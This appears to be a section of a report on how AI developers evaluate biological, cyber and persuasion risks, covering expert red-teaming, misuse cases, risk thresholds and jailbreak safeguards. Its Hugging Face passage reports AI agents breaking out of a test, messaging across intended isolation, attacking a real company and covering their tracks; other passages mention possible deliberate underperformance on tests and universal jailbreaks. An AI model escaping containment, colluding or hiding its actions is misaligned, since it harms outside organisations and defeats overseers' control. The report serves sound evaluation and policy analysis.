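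## Expert assessments and observed misuse

Some evidence about AI models comes from individual cases that someone has to judge. For example, a virologist might spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model and report how far she got, or a developer might find in its records that someone has misused its model. Such cases can provide evidence about things that no test measures, including whether a model has good ideas and what criminals do with it. But the conclusions depend heavily on who judges the cases and which cases they see.

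### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teamers are specialists, such as virologists or chemists, who try to get dangerous help from a model, usually a version without safeguards, and then judge its answers. Unlike a written test, they can press the model on a vague answer or notice that a plausible-sounding plan would fail.

Expert assessors often have little time. Anthropic has run three-day assessments with Deloitte, the consulting firm that graded its trial of weapons plans. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which virologists questioned the model by hand while other staff ran automated tests. SecureBio first had access on 26 October, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week. A real weapons project would take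 months, so if an expert gets no useful help from a model in three days, that is mainly evidence that the model doesn't help quickly.

Anthropic relied heavily on experts when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace rare weapons specialists. The outside reviewers who questioned the RNA test accepted this conclusion but objected that it may be based on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

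The arithmetic for failed runs also applies to experts. Suppose three chemists try the model and none gets serious help. Even if 63% of comparable chemists could get such help, all three members of a panel would fail to get it 5% of the time. With nine experts, that 63% falls to 28%. These are worst cases, and experts can also explain why the model didn't help them, which a count of failures can't show. Still, three people can't cover all the ways a determined specialist might use a model.

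How a developer combines the experts' ratings also matters. If three experts rate a model's help from 1 (none) to 5 (decisive) and give it 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2 and the median is 1, and either would look reassuring in a system card. The median is a fair summary of what a typical specialist would gain. But if one successful team is enough for a catastrophe, the developer should care most about the 4, and should find out whether that expert prompted the model better or had lower standards. One way to check is to have the other two experts grade the same conversation.

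Expert assessments also lack a control group. A chemist who says a model saved her a month is guessing how long the work would have taken without it. In persuasion research, people's judgments of a message poorly predict its actual effect, and nobody has shown that weapons experts judge uplift more accurately.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for keeping the assessment in-house. Anthropic gave outside parties a near-final version of the model to study some other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic at least let an outsider examine the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Readers would then not have to rely solely on Anthropic's judgement, and the hazardous details would stay private.

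Anthropic has good reason to rely on experts, because no automated test yet measures strategic judgement. Someone developing a new weapon has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing and foresee which obstacles will make the project fail. Nobody has an answer key for a weapon that doesn't exist, and writing one would be dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic called the development of novel weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model". It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as low "but with substantial uncertainty", because it judged that the model could not yet give well-resourced teams uplift in making such weapons. The lack of an automated test doesn't justify using so few experts, however. The reviewers also warned that slow assessments by people may become impractical as models improve faster.

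OpenAI has begun trying to automate parts of scientific judgement. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of two exploratory tests:

- **Bio-Probe** gives the model a hypothesis and the details of an experiment, and asks how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised them.
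- **EUREKA-Bench** asks the model to invent a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be. It measures the method's accuracy and grades its novelty separately.

Bio-Probe comes close to measuring the skill of choosing which ideas to test, but it covers only 21 results. If each result settled one hypothesis, random guessing would get at least two thirds of them right about 9% of the time. EUREKA-Bench measures creativity on problems whose answers a computer can check, which excludes devising a new biological threat.

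### Four assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, four groups had assessed what it could do in biology, and their results supported different conclusions.

| Assessor | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own tests for the High and Critical levels | Slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests, slightly better overall on the Critical ones |
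| Sequitur Research | Laboratory work in simulation | Large improvement |
| SecureBio | Knowledge, and research tasks at a computer | Some scores up and some down |
| Two experts in pandemic science | Ideas for new biological threats | Weak |

Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design checks on its own results. According to OpenAI's description of the test, quoted by Turner, the work would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once it started. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so the result applies more to an attacker with such a facility than to someone working in a garage. A simulation also contains only the problems its designers thought to include.

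SecureBio found "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on an updated version that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its success. It improved modestly on the test about dangerous human pathogens but did worse on everyday molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge.

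The results on computer tasks were mixed as well. In one test, the model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology using only the papers that described them. Its versions reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance. On a test of getting around the checks that companies make before they sell synthetic DNA, the safeguards-off version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

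SecureBio, an outside tester, considered its finding about refusals the most important. With OpenAI's filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the DNA-screening test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version before release that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

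OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of its model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacked specialist knowledge and was at an early stage of planning. OpenAI has not published the details because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas. Turner quotes the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

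That verdict is reassuring about novices who ask a model for ideas. It is weaker evidence about specialists, because the experts deliberately did not use the kind of knowledge that Anthropic's fellows needed to get useful answers from Mythos 5.1. The exercise was also a pilot, so OpenAI had no earlier result to compare it with.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the abilities are separated. A model can get better at carrying out long experiments while its specialist knowledge stays about the same and its ideas remain poor. OpenAI's advertising fits this pattern. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists, citing a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on scientific work at a computer and a record score on a test that includes running experiments on a simulated system. These tasks are more like Sequitur's test than a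 written exam. The DNA-screening test is an exception, since it also involves a long task but the score on it fell.

If the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, that could explain a few falling scores, but it would not easily explain why the same model did so well for Sequitur. The mixed results alone don't show that the model held back.

OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry. Its system card has separate sections for the High evaluations, the Critical evaluations, and "additional informational assessments". The work by Sequitur and SecureBio appears from the section numbers to belong to the last group, so OpenAI seems to have based the rating mainly on its own tests and treated the outside results as background.

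Sequitur's result could hardly have changed the rating, because OpenAI had not yet decided what score on that test would be worrying. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach Critical in biology either by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or by carrying out the whole process of making a threat, using laboratory equipment, without human help. The two experts' verdict is some evidence that the model cannot do the first, at least for simple prompts. Sequitur's test is the most relevant to the second, and it is where the model improved most, so the lack of a threshold is a real gap.

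High still seems a reasonable rating, since nobody reported that the model could complete such a process in a real laboratory. But OpenAI can't use Sequitur's test to rule out Critical until it sets a threshold for that test. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in the system card for GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for biologists, that its tests measure specific abilities and don't fully assess whether a model could cause biological harm. OpenAI also says it has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology and is working out four scenarios in detail.

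### Misuse that developers have found

Developers also monitor how people use their models. Usage records show what people attempted with their own skills and under their own deadlines, conditions that no tester can fully imitate.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the report includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It said the cases "provide evidence of capability" but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon. It did not name the scientists and said it could not assert that they intended harm.

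This claim is rightly cautious, because the same experiment can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and a record of someone's questions may not reveal which they had in mind. The cases are also weak evidence of uplift. A working scientist may have been able to do the same work without Claude, only more slowly, and Anthropic has no similar scientist working without Claude for comparison. The cases do show that trained people found Claude useful enough to use it for this kind of work, which a high score on a written test can't show.

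Five cases don't show how common such misuse is. They would imply about ten in all if Anthropic's monitoring detects half of them, and about 250 if it detects one in fifty. Nobody outside the company knows the detection rate, and Anthropic can't know it precisely because it can't count what it missed. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean more misuse or just better monitoring. Anthropic also chose the report's cases as the "most notable and novel" it had identified, so there may be others it didn't include. People who run a freely available model on their own computers don't appear in any developer's records.

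The rest of the report covers less exotic harms. CBS News describes how accounts linked to Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to write material, make it look like independent news, and spread it on social media. These cases show that propagandists find models useful for producing content, but not that the content changed anyone's mind. Users in China and West Africa used Claude to build and run surveillance operations, and in some cases it did work that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. The uplift here is mostly in labour, since a state security service could hire programmers but can watch more people if it doesn't need to.

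### An espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI misuse in cybersecurity is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

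A model that can't complete an attack by itself can still do most of the work in one that succeeds. At the time of the GTG-1002 attacks, no model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but GTG-1002's operators chose the targets, made the important decisions and could give up on an organisation that proved difficult.

Claude's share of the work does not directly measure uplift. If people had to do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its results. A state-sponsored group could also have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account. The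 case is good evidence that a model could do much of the work in real intrusions in 2025, though the estimate of 80–90% depends on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody set out to misuse a model in the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test in July 2026, hacked into Hugging Face's systems and tried to cover their tracks. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

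These counts are much better than those in a typical misuse report, because the investigators knew how many agents there were and what each had done. About 58% of the agents took part, but they influenced one another, so the incident is closer to a single event than to 1,200 separate trials. We therefore can't infer that an agent in a similar test has a 58% chance of joining an attack.

Bensinger attributes the break-in to OpenAI's agents but does not name the model they used. OpenAI's leading released model at the time was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High for cybersecurity. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. But developers also test unreleased models, so the agents may have used one with no published rating.

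If the agents ran Sol, the break-in is consistent with Sol's rating. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model counts as High if it can automate a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. A break-in at a real technology company, with no person directing it, is strong evidence that the model had reached at least that level.

It is less clear whether the incident should have earned the model a Critical rating. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. One break-in doesn't show that the model meets the first condition, which requires success against many systems. The second is a closer match, and in one respect the agents went beyond it, since nobody had given them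 the goal of attacking Hugging Face. Whether they met it depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new their strategy was.

The incident weakens OpenAI's reason for placing Sol below Critical, which was that the model had not completed an attack on a hardened target by itself in testing. If each of the 700 agents had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 50%. A tester who ran one agent ten times would almost certainly see only failures. The real agents also shared what they learned, which probably improved their chances. A rating based on agents working alone or in small groups can therefore be accurate for those conditions and still understate what large numbers of agents running the same model can do.

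Bensinger notes similar incidents at Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic had set those tests up incorrectly, so the breaches are weaker evidence that a model can escape from a secure environment. They do support the claim that models other than OpenAI's can break into real organisations.

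## How thresholds are set and compared across biology, cyber and persuasion

Whether the Hugging Face break-in should have been rated Critical depends partly on what OpenAI means by "hardened" and "many". Other ratings also depend on wording, because the wording of a threshold determines what a tester has to find. Developers word their thresholds very differently for biology, cyber and persuasion, and they require different amounts of proof before they act.

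### The current wording

The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, none of which covers hacking or persuasion. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and kept High and Critical levels for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists risks that signatories must assess, but they have to define the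 measurable levels themselves.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Outcome | Compared with | Autonomy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated | Model helps people | Overall judgement, no fixed test |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Designing and using a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, or worse | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Model replaces the specialist | Overall judgement, no fixed test |
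| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Making a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Model helps people | Automated tests, then closer study |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or the model itself | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a known or new one | Not stated | Help is enough for the first; no human involvement in the second | Automated tests, then closer study |
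| OpenAI, cyber, High | Attackers using the model | Attacks on a larger scale | Existing bottlenecks | Model automates whole operations, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Automated tests, then closer study |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new strategies against hardened targets | Not stated | No human involvement, or only a general goal | Automated tests, then closer study |
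| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyber | Attackers using the model (for weapons, those with low to medium resources) | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Harm expected without the model | Model helps people | Early-warning tests |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | The model, in conversation | Large, systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | Harm expected without the model | Model does the persuading | Early-warning tests |
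| EU Code, weapons and cyber | Malicious actors | Much lower barriers to an attack, or much greater impact | Not stated | Not specified | State-of-the-art tests and other evidence |
| EU Code, harmful manipulation | Anyone using the model to influence people | Distorted beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers | Not stated | Not specified | State-of-the-art tests and other evidence |

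The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. If a developer compares each new model with the AI that people already have, the gain may always look small. Suppose ten successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 20% over the one before. After the tenth, the chance is about six times what it was at the start. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023, shows the whole increase.

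Autonomy matters more for cyber thresholds than for biology thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber requires the model to work alone or from a general goal, while in biology a model can reach Critical just by helping an expert develop a new threat. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably fall short of the cyber level because people chose the targets and made the main decisions, even though Claude did most of the work.

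Google DeepMind defines its levels by expected harm, which testers can't measure by studying the model alone. They also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

Anthropic has changed its threshold for advanced weapons several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By February 2026, a model would reach the threshold if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced groups, including teams backed by experts, use new weapons to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

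On 26 May 2026, Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with a narrower condition. A model now meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to making new weapons. In its notes to the new wording, Anthropic suggests that there might be hundreds of suitable specialists in the world. It gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model's help, the team must be able to do everything from designing the agent to using it.

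The change drew wider attention in August, when Anthropic published a Risk Report that used the new threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic said it made the change so that the wording would more closely match the threat it is concerned about. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the new wording a clarification and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold would hold under either version. The old wording was loose, since a model that saves an expert a few weeks of reading might count as a significant help. The new wording names a specific barrier, so testers know whose skills to compare the model with.

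In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the blogger thezvi rejected the word "clarification" for the change, noting that Anthropic's own policy document calls it a revision. He argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. In his view, a lack of top specialists is only one of many barriers to making a new weapon, and a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. He also doubted that a model has to support the whole process to be dangerous.

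*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise treats the change as raising the threshold, and questions Anthropic's decision to run only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trial. Anthropic had judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on parts of two tests, and the threshold had just changed.

Anthropic's new threshold is probably harder to reach in practice, though not "strictly harder." Anthropic raised the requirement for the help a model can give, which is where current models fall short. But it also lowered the amount of damage required. The earlier threat model concerned weapons far worse than COVID-19, whereas the new threshold includes weapons comparable to it.

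The August report also makes it harder to defend calling the change in wording a "clarification". In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift in making new weapons. If its newer models may give significant uplift, they may have reached the old threshold, and whether they count as crossing the threshold may depend on the new wording. In May, thezvi had urged Anthropic to disclose any model that crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and Anthropic's August statement comes close to doing so.

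In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring the others. He thinks companies can sometimes loosen a rule, but should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a model is about to cross it. He now expects developers to change a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically hasn't crossed one. If he is right, the wording of a threshold is a poor guide to what a company will do, and outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement.

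Anthropic has narrowed the lower threshold too. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the predecessor of CB-1 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike CB-1, the predecessor didn't require the weapon to have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

### Two standards of proof

A developer can wait to apply stronger safeguards until tests prove that a model has reached a threshold, or apply them as soon as it cannot rule that out. If the evidence is unclear, only the second rule requires the stronger safeguards.

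Each rule risks a different mistake. After a false alarm, scientists and security engineers face needless refusals, and users may have to wait longer for the model. After a missed danger, attackers get a dangerous model without the safeguards meant to stop them. Suppose the tests leave a probability *q* that the model has the capability, a false alarm costs *F*, and a missed danger costs *M*. If the safeguards work, applying them has the lower expected cost when:

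*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, so *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply safeguards once *q* exceeds 5%. A developer who waits until *q* reaches 95% is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. If *q* is 30%, the first developer applies the safeguards and the second doesn't, although they agree about the evidence.

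The choice of rule also affects how hard a developer tries to find a capability. If safeguards are required only once a capability is proven, a developer that tests carelessly finds less and has fewer safeguards to add. A rule that requires safeguards when a capability is merely in doubt gives the developer a reason to test well, because careless testing leaves more doubt. But as models saturate the available tests, this rule eventually applies to nearly every new model.

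In biology, developers have mostly applied safeguards at the lower threshold when they were unsure whether a model had reached it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the safeguards for a High model in August 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", committing itself to safeguards without claiming proof that the model has those capabilities.

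Anthropic's policy once relied more on tests chosen in advance. The 2023 version included a safety margin, meant to ensure that a model with six times the effective computing power would still be below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the margin in October 2024 because it found that the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, which put the burden of proof on whoever claimed the model was safe.

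That case has become harder to make. Anthropic (2026) said in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, which makes the uncertain verdict less important.

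For CB-2, by contrast, a developer can conclude that a model falls short by pointing to one missing ability. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a LessWrong forum post, calls this a bias towards finding that models have not crossed the threshold. To show that a model has crossed it, an evaluator needs evidence that the model can support almost the whole process of making a weapon, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish.

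A threshold can be much harder to cross if it requires several abilities at once. Suppose making a new weapon requires five separate abilities, and an evaluator is 80% sure that a model has each one. If these judgements are independent, she should be only 33% sure that it has all five. She would then be more likely to judge that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, even though she thinks it probably has each ability. A missing ability is good evidence of safety only if attackers can neither supply it themselves nor hire someone who can.

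The post proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 but adding warning levels between them, based on things a developer can measure. These might include how much faster people complete one stage of the work, or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers more safeguards. The warning levels would help only if the stages chosen were real obstacles, since a model can greatly speed up a stage that was never holding anyone back.

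In cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened its internal controls on GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, but gave it that rating only after it had produced working attacks. OpenAI could wait for that proof because its experts could safely let the model attempt attacks, whereas a developer can't let a model try to make a biological weapon.

### Where a numerical cut-off comes from

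Developers often base a test's pass mark on human scores. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calls a virology test score "notable" if it matches or exceeds the expert average, and it bases the marks for the RNA design task on the human participants' scores. These marks are easy to understand, but they don't indicate how much harm a model that reaches them could cause.

Test thresholds also do not decide the verdict. Opus 4.8 scored 0.89 on one of the two long virology tasks and 0.77 on the other, just below the 0.80 threshold. Anthropic still gave the model the CB-1 safeguards.

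A risk model can work back from a level of harm to a test result. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, does this kind of calculation in the other direction. He starts with a capability result, such as how many more people with a science degree could make a certain virus with AI help. He then estimates how many of them would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how many people would die. Some of these estimates come from past attacks and others from expert judgement, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

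In its simplest form, the calculation is:

extra deaths per year = *N* × *p* × (*U* − 1) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, *U* is the uplift (the factor by which the model multiplies that chance), and *H* is the number of deaths from a successful attack. If *T* is the highest number of extra deaths per year that someone is willing to tolerate, the highest acceptable uplift is:

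*U* = 1 + *T* / (*N* × *p* × *H*)

This example uses invented numbers. There are two attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a successful attack kills 500,000 people, and the tolerated increase is 180 deaths a year. Without the model, the expected toll is 2 × 0.0001 × 500,000 = 100 deaths a year. The highest acceptable uplift is 1 + 180/100, or 2.8. The table shows how changing one assumption affects that limit.

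| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Highest acceptable uplift |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.8× |
| Chance of success without the model is 1 in 1,000 | 1.2× |
| Chance of success without the model is 1 in 100,000 | 19× |
| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 1.4× |
| Safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from getting help | 19× |
| Tolerated increase is 18 deaths a year | 1.2× |

Nobody knows the chance of success to within a factor of ten, and that uncertainty alone moves the limit from 1.2 to 19. Someone has to choose the tolerated number of deaths, because research can't discover it, and the people who bear the risk usually have no say in the choice.

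The invented numbers reproduce the 2.8× that Anthropic used as the limit of acceptable risk, but countless other combinations would too. The figure dates from 2025, when Anthropic reported its weapons-planning trials in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models. Anthropic attributed it to its threat modelling, but Ho and Berg, who reviewed these evaluations, found it unclear where the thresholds came from. Without the inputs, an outsider can't tell whether 2.8× is cautious or lax.

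Anthropic's trial also measured a different kind of uplift from the one in the formula. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high may raise the chance of making a weapon by a much larger factor, or hardly at all. To compare the trial's result with a risk-based limit, Anthropic needs a way to convert a plan's score into a chance of success.

Another way to connect a test to risk is to ask forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe that kills more than 100,000 people or does over $1 trillion of damage, and how that risk would change if AI matched a top team of experts on the virology test. The biologists' median estimate rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The superforecasters' rose less than twofold, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Someone willing to accept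 up to a 2.8-fold increase in risk would therefore accept this result using the superforecasters' estimates but not the biologists'.

### Reporting standards

Readers can check a developer's verdict only if the developer publishes enough about its tests. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, lists what a system card should disclose about chemical and biological tests:

- how the test relates to a threat, how many items it has, and how the tester graded it;
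- which version of the model took it, with what safeguards, tools and budget;
- the full results, with their uncertainty, and how people did on the same test;
- how the developer got from the results to its conclusion.

The most important step for thresholds is to state beforehand which result would change the developer's mind, because the developer then can't easily explain away an unwelcome score. Sequitur's laboratory simulation had no such threshold, so even a large improvement on it had no agreed meaning.

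STREAM mainly covers tests that models take, but the same rules would help with trials that have human participants. The conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4 depends on what Anthropic meant by "±", and one sentence of explanation would have made the meaning clear. Some details have to stay private, because a published question can leak into training data and a published threat pathway might help an attacker. But a developer can safely publish the number of questions, the budget and the error bars.

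Good reporting doesn't make a test valid. A system card could meet every item in STREAM and still rely on a multiple-choice test that has little to do with laboratory work, though readers would be able to see how much weight the developer had placed on that test.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's tracked categories

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included thresholds for persuasion. A model would reach High if its content was as persuasive as that of people who change opinion across a country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

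The new framework tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion least clearly meets the severity condition and the last one. Its effects on opinion mostly fade within months, opponents can reply, and real campaigns rarely change many votes. Investigating misuse is also a reasonable response to persuasion, which depends heavily on reach, because a propagandist who needs to hold millions of conversations leaves more traces than someone asking about a virus.

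There are good arguments for making persuasion a tracked category. Even if voters' opinions later drift back, a country can't easily rerun an election. Investigations begin only after people have started using a model, whereas a tracked category would oblige OpenAI to test persuasion before release. Investigations are also poorly suited to the scenario in which persuasion looks most dangerous, where the operator of a popular chatbot steers its users, because banning abusive accounts doesn't restrain the operator.

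OpenAI removed its persuasion category before the strongest evidence appeared, which is that models have out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations. That doesn't prove that a model could match someone who changes opinion across a country, but under the old framework OpenAI would at least have had to decide whether it was enough for a High rating.

OpenAI has signed the EU Code, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, so it is still committed to assessing that risk. Anthropic has also signed, and it tests how well its models can run influence campaigns, but not under its main safety policy. thezvi, who thinks persuasion belongs in that policy, notes that Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off did better at running such a campaign than Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind has the most explicit threshold of the three, but words such as "substantially" and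 "high stakes" leave much to its judgement.

### Threats or convenience

Thresholds differ across domains partly because the threats differ. A pandemic can't be undone, and when Anthropic explained its original weapons threshold, it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve along with attacks. It therefore makes sense in biology to add safeguards while the evidence of danger is still uncertain. In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw can also help someone repair it, and OpenAI argues that defenders should have such models before attackers do. A false alarm does more harm there, because safeguards that block security work can leave flaws unrepaired. This is a reason to require more proof of danger in cyber than in biology, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can also kill people.

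Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold also reflects a judgement about severity, because its policy is meant for the worst harms, such as threats to human survival or global stability. thezvi understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough, but still finds it odd to leave cyber out of the core threat models. His objection is stronger now that models have broken into real organisations during tests.

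Developers seem to decide whether a domain deserves a threshold mainly by how bad they think the worst outcome would be, and less by how easily they can measure the harm. Researchers have measured persuasion in randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people, yet it is not among the domains with the firmest thresholds. Nobody has measured its effect on a whole population, but developers don't apply the same precaution to it as they do to biology.

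The cyber thresholds describe acts that a model performs, because OpenAI's experts can watch a model break into a browser. No one can watch a novice make a weapon, so the biology thresholds describe help to people, and evaluators rely on written tests, partial tasks and opinion. This division leaves developers less confident about what people can do with a model's help, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, than about what a model can do alone on a test machine.

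The weak treatment of persuasion is the hardest to justify on the evidence. Nobody has tested at scale developers' assumption that its worst outcomes are less severe than a pandemic, though they may be right. Developers accept proxies in biology and could also use them for persuasion, setting thresholds for how far a model out-persuades skilled people, how much of the effect remains after a month, and how many users the product reaches. Published studies have already measured the first two, and the developer knows the third.

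## How capability claims inform deployment decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's rules. The two decisions are consistent because a threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, and the developer can release the model once it judges those safeguards good enough. That judgment is a separate claim from the one about capability, and it needs its own evidence.

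### What a claim about safeguards has to show

A filter doesn't make a model worse at biology, so the capability claim stays true when the filter is on. The safeguard claim covers what people can do with the model when safeguards are in place, and how often those safeguards fail.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes seven criteria for releasing a model under ASL-3, the company's stronger safeguards: a threat model, several layers of defence, attempts to break the safeguards, quick repairs, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and equal protection wherever the model runs.

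Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. According to a companion report by Anthropic, the worst of these get detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons project takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it put the new filters on an older model and offered outsiders rewards for breaking them. They and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix the weaknesses.

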